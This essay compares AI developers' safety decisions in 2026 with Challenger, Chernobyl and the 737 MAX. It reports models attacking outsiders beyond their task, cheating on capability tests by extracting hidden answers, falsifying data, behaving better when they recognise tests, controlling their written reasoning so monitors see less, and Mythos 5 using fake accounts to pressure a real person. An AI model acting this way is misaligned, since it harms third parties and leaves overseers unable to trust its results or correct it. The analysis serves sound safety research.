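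Outside evaluators may find problems that lead a company to wait, but giving evaluators access does not itself slow development. Neither company promised to slow down alone, which is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy in February. The proposal therefore depends on other developers and governments.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

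Zuckerberg's view had some support, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all delayed some work without an agreement between them. But OpenAI's two general training pauses lasted only two weeks and 11 days, so they don't show whether a company would wait alone for a repair that took a year.

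## Why warning signs about AI are harder to read than O-ring or reactor data

A pause helps an AI developer decide only if the developer can learn something during it. Thiokol's engineers could take a booster apart, measure how deeply hot gas had burned each O-ring and often trace the gas's path. Failures in AI systems are more diffuse, and it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning or normal. Barkett and colleagues concede that this difference weakens their comparison between NASA and AI developers, but they think it makes the danger greater, because nobody can correct a fault they can't see. That may be right, but unclear signs also make false alarms more likely, and a developer that stopped for every oddity might never release anything.

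### What O-ring and reactor data had

A warning sign is easiest to act on when people can measure it, can explain how it leads to failure, have agreed on a limit and know what failure would look like. It also helps if the system can't react to being tested.

| Property | O-ring erosion | Reactivity margin at Chernobyl | Misbehaviour by AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured quantity | Yes, in thousandths of an inch | Yes, in equivalent control rods, but slow to calculate | Partly: the rate varies with the test and the scoring |
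| A physical model linking it to failure | Partly: it covered only rings that sealed | Yes, though engineers did important calculations only after the accident | No |
| An agreed limit | None allowed by the design, then a figure that engineers revised | Yes, 15 rods | Mostly exploratory for loss of control |
| A known failure | Yes, gas burning through the joint | Known to the designers but not the operators | Partly: break-ins have happened, but a lasting loss of control has not |
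| A subject that cannot react to the test | Yes | Yes | No |

The best data were about the reactor, although its operators didn't have them. Anyone who knew about the positive scram effect and saw how low the reactivity margin had fallen could have worked out that pressing the emergency button was dangerous.

Thiokol's model of the O-rings was incomplete, but it made a prediction that a measurement could contradict, as one did in 1985. AI developers have no comparable model. If an AI system attacks outsiders in 29 per cent of simulated runs, no theory converts that rate into an expected number of attacks per million real tasks.

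### Results that depend on the test

Even measurements of a model's ability can be in doubt. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

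In June METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The margins of error were wide, at 5 to 40 hours for the lowest estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one.

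METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. NASA's managers argued about what 0.053 inches of O-ring erosion meant, but they did not have three different measurements of the same ring.

Tests of misbehaviour have a similar weakness. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models simulated hacking challenges that allowed attacks only on certain networks. Earlier attempts had failed, and the model seemed to have internet access by accident. It could try to reach its target by slipping malicious code into a public software project, a kind of supply-chain attack. Other AI models simulated the results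 of its commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

In AISI's test, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 29 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. In OpenAI's own test, based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol had often attacked and Astra never had. Both tests measured whether a stuck model would attack something outside its task. A manager who saw only OpenAI's result would think Astra much safer than Sol, although AISI's result suggests the opposite.

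AISI's figure also changed when its test changed. In an earlier version, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Souly and colleagues got 29 per cent after making the simulation more realistic, and AISI reported 32 per cent in November. The rise from 12 to 29 per cent is much too large to be chance, though the rise from 29 to 32 could easily be.

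A single sentence in the instructions could have an even larger effect. When AISI added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to ten scenarios where Astra had attacked most often, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. An attack rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and customers will write instructions that nobody has tested.

### Models that recognise a test

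An O-ring seals or leaks the same way whether or not an engineer is watching, but a model may behave better if it recognises a test. Recent models recognise tests more often. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run.

Apollo tested Astra before its release in 2026. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing.

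Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at a rate *r*. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, testers will observe a rate of (1 − *a*)*r*. When *a* is one half, the real rate is twice the observed one, which a cautious developer could allow for. When *a* is 99 per cent, the real rate is a hundred times the observed one. Testers know only how often a model writes down its suspicions, so they may underestimate *a*. The formula is a worst case, though, because a model that suspects a test may behave as it would have anyway.

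A model can also look worse in a test than it is, because it may do things to people it believes are simulated that it would not do to real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 89 per cent of runs in AISI's tests, Astra stated that the results of its commands were fabricated. Astra was right, so its attacks may be weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets.

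Still, a model's belief that nobody is real is not very reassuring, because it can be wrong. Astra once judged a 64-character code to be fake because it miscounted the characters as 63. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

### Written reasoning as an instrument

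Much of what investigators know about a model's motives comes from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was shorter than its predecessor's and more often left out the evidence that a monitor would need.

Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models questions along with instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed the instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the correct answer.

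Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to evade its monitors. Even then, sabotage almost never escaped a sensitive monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. But OpenAI did not know why Astra had gained so much control over its reasoning, and warned that if such reasoning became harder to monitor, it could soon be much less confident of detecting many forms of misbehaviour.

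A model's written reasoning can mislead investigators even if the model isn't hiding anything. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often justified attacks with bad arguments. For instance, it inferred that whoever ran a software project was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed a similar attack because the model's reasoning made the attack seem acceptable.

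### Removing the sign or the cause

When developers catch a model cheating, they can train it further to penalise the cheating they detect. The model may then stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat only where it is unlikely to be caught. Both earn the same reward in training, so a fall in detected cheating doesn't show which has happened.

In AISI's November results, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of simulated runs, while three later Anthropic models did so in 1 per cent or fewer. But the later models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not say with confidence that the later models were better aligned, because those models might just have recognised the test.

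Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, raised a similar worry about Astra. Several kinds of misbehaviour that were common in GPT-5.6 had almost disappeared, and he thought this looked like "papering over specific problems", Transformer reported. The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* adds that serious misbehaviour had halved in OpenAI's replays of its employees' coding tasks while minor misbehaviour was almost as common as before. The figures in OpenAI's system card, which the company has revised since the launch, do not support that argument, because minor flags also fell, from 19.5 to 13.6 per cent of tasks.

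OpenAI's better reply to Greenblatt is that Astra improved on tests it had not trained for. In one of them, which OpenAI built after training had finished, a model working on a task met a barrier, such as being denied access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. This is evidence of a broader change, since a model that had only learned to avoid particular mistakes should have done worse on unfamiliar ones. But it doesn't rule out that Astra had become better at recognising tests in general.

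Some of the halving in serious misbehaviour could be due to weaker detection. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those replays by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If a new joint had stopped the O-rings from burning, engineers would not have had to ask whether the damage had just become harder to see.

METR called GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour a reassuring sign, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and covering its tracks, it would probably also notice something worse. METR said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

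Less misbehaviour could be bad news, as more could, because the cause of a fall matters more than the fall itself. To judge whether a fall was reassuring, a developer would need to know what it had changed in training and whether misbehaviour also fell in situations that the model could not recognise as tests. METR thought that an outsider could not establish this through ordinary testing before a release, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

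### What AI testers can do that NASA couldn't

The O-ring data look clearer in hindsight than they did to the people on the prelaunch teleconference, who had ring temperatures for only two flights. Even the full record was short, and NASA could not launch the same shuttle again on a warmer day to see what would change.

AI developers can repeat a test thousands of times. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, its rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. The space shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch, so this rule could only put the chance of disaster below about one in eight per flight. Apollo ran its data task another 20,000 times with instructions that explained the harm false data would do, and Astra never falsified anything. By the same rule, its rate of falsification under those conditions is below about 0.015 per cent.

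Large samples also make it easier to compare models. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and found serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally prone to it, a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in 10,000 comparisons. That is stronger statistical evidence than the shuttle's flight record gave for the effect of cold.

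To check whether the replays looked real, OpenAI asked a model to pick the genuine record from a pair. The model chose Astra's simulated record 42.6 per cent of the time, when perfect imitation would give 50. Astra expressed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, but it still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags in tasks where neither model did so. These checks leave some doubt, but NASA had no equivalent for its ground firings with repaired putty.

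Repeating a test reduces the role of chance but can't correct a fault in the test itself. If a model recognises a test scenario, we learn little more about real use from 20,000 runs than from one. The results also go out of date quickly. Every shuttle flight up to the *Challenger* accident used the same basic joint, so each one added to the record, whereas a new AI model may behave quite differently from the last.

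AISI's capability tests show how fast this can happen. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI stressed that such results show only the minimum a model can do.

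Developers can also record the numbers a model computes as it works, whereas nobody could watch an O-ring seal in flight. OpenAI is investigating monitors that use these numbers instead of the model's written reasoning. But developers can record all of the numbers without knowing what they mean, much as an engineer could measure O-ring erosion exactly without understanding how the joint behaves.

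Some warning signs need little interpretation. In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, with real internet access. Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real person's software project. It created several fake accounts to press that person to accept the change, and tried to trick other people's AI assistants into helping.

People still disagreed about what the incident meant. One view was that the fault lay largely in the test. The software developer Simon Willison found the incident "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the models internet access and turned off safeguards against hacking. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken two unauthorised actions, pointed out that nobody had explicitly told the models what they could do on the internet.

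AISI tested that explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation. It took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on just before the attack, added evidence that the person was real and not part of the exercise, and let the model continue from there. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When AISI also added a section telling it not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. The Rogers Commission could test new O-rings in a laboratory, but it could not rerun the launch with the same joint and change one condition at a time.

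### Would catching a model make a developer stop?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that even catching a model trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop. Redwood's *Catching AIs red-handed* describes a simple policy called "catch-then-shut-down", under which a developer stops using a model that has demonstrably tried to escape, and acknowledges that this may seem an absurdly weak thing to ask. *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, also from Redwood, urges researchers to prepare for developers that knowingly deploy a scheming model, one that secretly works against them.

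Even a careful developer could carry on after a warning sign. It might reasonably wonder whether the model had been confused or whether more training would solve the problem, and one incident would seldom settle either question. If stopping would be very expensive, managers would also have a motive to accept the answer that let them continue.

The events of 2026 only partly support Shlegeris. Someone with his pessimism would probably not have expected OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, or GPT-6.1 Astra to be shelved. But OpenAI's pauses were short, and it had GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year. It also kept relying on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests OpenAI published in September, Sol monitored Astra's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

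None of these incidents quite matches the case Shlegeris had in mind. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to cheat on a test, and OpenAI could treat the break-in as a failure of containment. It would be harder to explain a model caught trying to escape for its own purposes that way, and no developer is publicly known to have had to decide how to respond to one.

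## Which mechanisms would carry over to decisions about AI

Barkett and colleagues believe theirs is the first sustained attempt to apply the normalization of deviance to AI developers. They studied *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and identified four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. People gain false assurance by treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Structural secrecy arises when departments and layers of management keep information from reaching the people who decide. Independent oversight weakens as regulators come to collaborate with the industry they oversee. Barkett and colleagues argue that all four already operate in AI development, so a company could complete every safety check and still drift towards disaster.

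The paper acknowledges that it can't prove AI companies are normalising deviance. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their policies, but both could also happen at organisations that were honestly learning under difficult conditions. The paper suggests a partial test. A company that is learning would tighten its policies after new safety findings, while one that is normalising deviance would loosen them after competitors' moves.

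In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, citing what competitors might do. OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its rules for training in September, after its agents had repeatedly reached the internet without permission. Competition may not fully explain Anthropic's change, because the person who led the rewrite also thought the old rules were distorting the company's safety work. Timing alone won't show whether a rival's launch or a safety incident prompted a revision, because both were so frequent in 2026 that almost any revision followed one of each.

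*Challenger*, Chernobyl and the 737 MAX involved six more specific mechanisms, and each needs conditions that AI developers may or may not meet.

### Promises that set the pace

A promise can distort a safety decision if the people deciding know that a delay would break it. OpenAI has met this condition at least once. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security followed. OpenAI said it took all security concerns seriously.

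Schedule pressure carries over to decisions about AI. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned around the start of October. He thought rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI did shelve a planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, so launch dates are evidently not fixed. But the emails are more direct evidence of schedule pressure than anything from the Chernobyl control room.

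### Acceptance of past anomalies

People normalise an anomaly when it keeps recurring without disaster and they can relax the standard it violates. AI developers have many anomalies they could normalise. DT Next counts about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach outside organisations, including American government websites.

AI developers have had less of a standard to relax than Thiokol, whose design allowed no O-ring erosion. Nobody had set a comparable limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions. Barkett and colleagues warn that without a mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. The security researcher Sean Heelan saw this happening at OpenAI. In a comment quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he complained that OpenAI assumed its training must go ahead and then tried to minimise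 incidents. He said it should train only if it could guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems.

OpenAI responded to the break-in by becoming stricter. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) commits the company to training its most advanced models with no live internet access. NASA's managers had instead responded to O-ring erosion by calculating how much of it they could accept. The mechanism carries over to AI in altered form, since a tolerated rate of misbehaviour could become the first standard anyone sets.

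### Lost knowledge

Knowledge of a hazard does not reach the people who decide when other people hold it, as happens in any large company. OpenAI says the leaders who restarted its hacking tests in July did not know about the agents' message board. The two employees' emails are an example of a different failure, because their warning did reach the executives.

Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI published an open letter asking its board and safety committees to protect open discussion of safety. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's reply that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Developers can at least keep complete records of what their agents do, while NASA could not keep such records of a joint in flight. But anyone who looked in the right place could see the message board, and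 records help only if somebody reads them and tells the people in charge. This mechanism carries over, and the evidence for it is the strongest of the six mechanisms.

### The burden of proof

Managers can reverse the burden of proof when the evidence is thin and nobody stops them from choosing who has to make the case. The evidence about AI is certainly thin. Barkett and colleagues say the reversal has already happened in AI, in the same way as at NASA.

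OpenAI's written rules put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement by AI "unless and until it can be done safely". NASA's rules also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch, but Marshall's managers reversed it in one evening.

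The reversal of the burden of proof is unproven for AI developers. A convincing example would be a meeting at which staff objected to a release and executives demanded proof of danger, but no developer has published a record of one. The reply to OpenAI's two employees comes close, but the executives appealed to the release date and did not ask for proof.

### Continuing after conditions change

The Chernobyl staff continued with a plan after one of its conditions had failed. Training an AI system creates a similar risk, because the model may become able to do things that its safeguards were not designed to stop. OpenAI's restart in July is the best example of a developer continuing too readily, since agents had already escaped once.

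OpenAI handled another case better. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how some staff began using a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and monitoring, and only then restored limited use. Software can also stop a training run automatically if someone has decided in advance what should trigger the stop. The mechanism carries over in altered form because the system itself changes, and its developers discover the change mainly through imperfect tests.

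### Blaming the user

Boeing could blame pilots because it relied on them to catch the aircraft's errors. AI developers rely on users in a similar way when a model asks permission before acting. OpenAI let users of its long-task model see and control more of what it was doing. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a poor fit for that arrangement because users can't correct actions that a model conceals. In tests, Astra sometimes acted without asking and was not always honest about what it had done.

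The developers' reliance on users therefore meets part of the condition. But the Hugging Face break-in happened in OpenAI's own tests, so there was no customer to blame. The nearest parallel is OpenAI's reply to the UK's AI Security Institute that nobody had told the models what they could do. No well-documented case has emerged in which a developer kept a faulty model on sale by blaming its users, so this mechanism is unproven.

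### When waiting pays

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows why a delay that made sense for *Challenger* might not make sense for an AI developer. Let *p* be the reduction in the chance of disaster from waiting, *L* the loss in a disaster, *C* the cost of delay, and *a* any extra chance of disaster that arises because rivals don't wait. Waiting pays if

*pL* > *C* + *aL*

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's minimum estimates of the risk, 13 per cent at 31°F and 2 per cent at 60°F, imply that waiting for warmer weather would have cut it by 11 percentage points. No rival's launch could endanger *Challenger*'s crew, so *a* was zero. Waiting was therefore the better choice if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as a few days' delay (1 ÷ 0.11), which it obviously was. Even if the estimated reduction in risk was ten times too high, the loss had to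 be only about 90 times as bad as the delay, and waiting would still have been right.

*Challenger* needed only warmer weather, so a delay would have helped even if nobody learned anything from it. An AI model left alone for a month is as dangerous as before. Suppose that it has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that waiting helps only if the developer finds and corrects the fault. The table shows how large the loss from a disaster must be, as a multiple of the loss from delay, for waiting to be worthwhile.

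| Chance that waiting finds and corrects the fault | If rivals add no risk | If rivals add half a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 times | 67 times |
| 50% | 100 times | 200 times |
| 25% | 200 times | Waiting never pays |
| 10% | 500 times | Waiting increases the risk |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a two-week delay cost OpenAI all its revenue for that period, about $2.7 billion at the rate reported in September, a $200 billion loss would be about 75 times the cost of the delay. At that ratio, waiting would be worthwhile only if a test was close to decisive. But the actual cost would be much lower, because the company could keep selling its existing models.

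When rivals add more risk than waiting removes, a larger possible loss strengthens the case against waiting. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pledge. But *a* is easy to exaggerate, since it includes only the risk created by the developer's waiting. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with no reported safety testing, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. If a rival would release such a model anyway, another developer's pause doesn't add to that risk.

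A developer without a decisive test can still use a delay well. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that a new training method cut covert misbehaviour by its o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent in tests, but cautions that the model may have become better at recognising when it is being tested, so it is hard to know how much safer such a result makes a model. By contrast, closing an escape route from a test environment reduces the danger whatever the model's motives are. A pause is therefore easiest to justify when there is something specific to repair.

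### How rivals and information affect the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models AI development as a race that only one team can win. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

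A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* (enmity) measures how much the team minds losing. A high *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If it reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance at

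*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader looks at its gap over the second team. It chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*, again up to 1. A leader with a close rival takes few precautions. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

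| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, though the other two cases can reverse in order of safety when both *µ* and *e* are low. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

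By late 2026, developers could compare each other's released models on public indexes. OpenAI also published its models' results on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help the industry agree on a measure of progress. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders could not verify the figures. Sharing information about capability makes a race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, who favour an agreement between developers as a way out. Sharing could still help if developers used the information to enforce such an agreement.

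The model leaves out much that matters. It assumes one winner and one release, and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, it assumes that a disaster hurts every firm equally. Real developers release AI systems repeatedly and can learn from each other's accidents. The model also leaves out whether teams can see each other's precautions. OpenAI complained that it had paused without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, and knowing might have made waiting easier.

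*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a calculation that shows why. Two developers each commit to being always safe or always unsafe. If an unsafe developer's chance of losing everything is below about 52 per cent, both choose to be unsafe. Above 92 per cent, both choose to be safe. In between, either outcome is stable, so each developer will take precautions if it expects the other to. These thresholds depend on the payoffs chosen for the game, but the middle range gives companies a reason to let each other verify their safety work.

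### Differences that cut both ways

A developer can withdraw a model it hosts, as OpenAI did with its long-task model, whereas nobody could recall *Challenger* after lift-off. Being able to withdraw a model makes a cautious trial more reasonable. But withdrawal doesn't undo a break-in, and a developer can't recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was withdrawn because it could produce child sexual abuse material but still circulates.

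Barkett and colleagues concede that AI developers are much more aware of their technology's dangers than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Awareness makes warnings easier to voice, but it can also make people more confident. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi, credits Anthropic with the best safety culture among the developers, yet describes staff there who expect to muddle through because they think they are better at operations than their rivals.

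AI can also harm people who never chose to use it, just as OpenAI's test affected Hugging Face, which was not taking part. A company that counts only its own losses will wait too rarely, because others bear much of the damage. Governments can make the company pay for some of that damage. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit after an accident comes too late to protect the victims, but the prospect of being sued makes future risky releases more expensive.

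AI systems now supply some of the evidence about their own safety, which has no parallel in the three disasters. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had more material than people could read in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the investigators' warning that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An AI system that shares the fault under investigation might also overlook or hide it, and the developer would then have less reason to wait.

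### Safety cases and outside evaluators

A safety case puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes one as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to development decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any advanced reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because the way new abilities emerge in AI models makes rigorous arguments difficult.

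Several of OpenAI's guidelines address failures like those in the earlier disasters. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that somebody outside the training team must write a dissent looking for flaws in the safety case, and the team must answer it. NASA's senior managers had no such document before *Challenger*'s launch. OpenAI's research leader, head of safety and chief scientist can also each veto the training run. The company wants a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem invalidates the safety case. The Chernobyl staff needed such a plan when they could not reach 700 megawatts.

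The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. By November, however, OpenAI also required safety reviews before internal use and release. A safety case can also fail if its assumptions are wrong. Boeing's hazard assessment for MCAS was a structured argument, like a safety case, but it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. Someone writing a dissent might catch such an assumption, but at OpenAI that person and all three people with a veto work for the company.

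Outside evaluators could help most with lost knowledge, if they can talk to the people who have it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which examine AI models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluators will get access to materials such as source code, training data and unreleased models, depending on the assessment. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they can verify it independently, but they may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

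This is less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group. She objected that evaluators could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI answered that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

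These restrictions matter because an evaluator who could talk freely to the team that had seen the message board might have alerted the leaders who restarted the tests. Companies have a reason for caution because evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as the FAA should have done at Boeing.

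Neither remedy reduces what a company loses by waiting when it has promises to keep and rivals close behind. OpenAI has proposed common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models exceeded an agreed level of ability. A careful company would then lose less by waiting, because its competitors would face the same requirement. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the standards.
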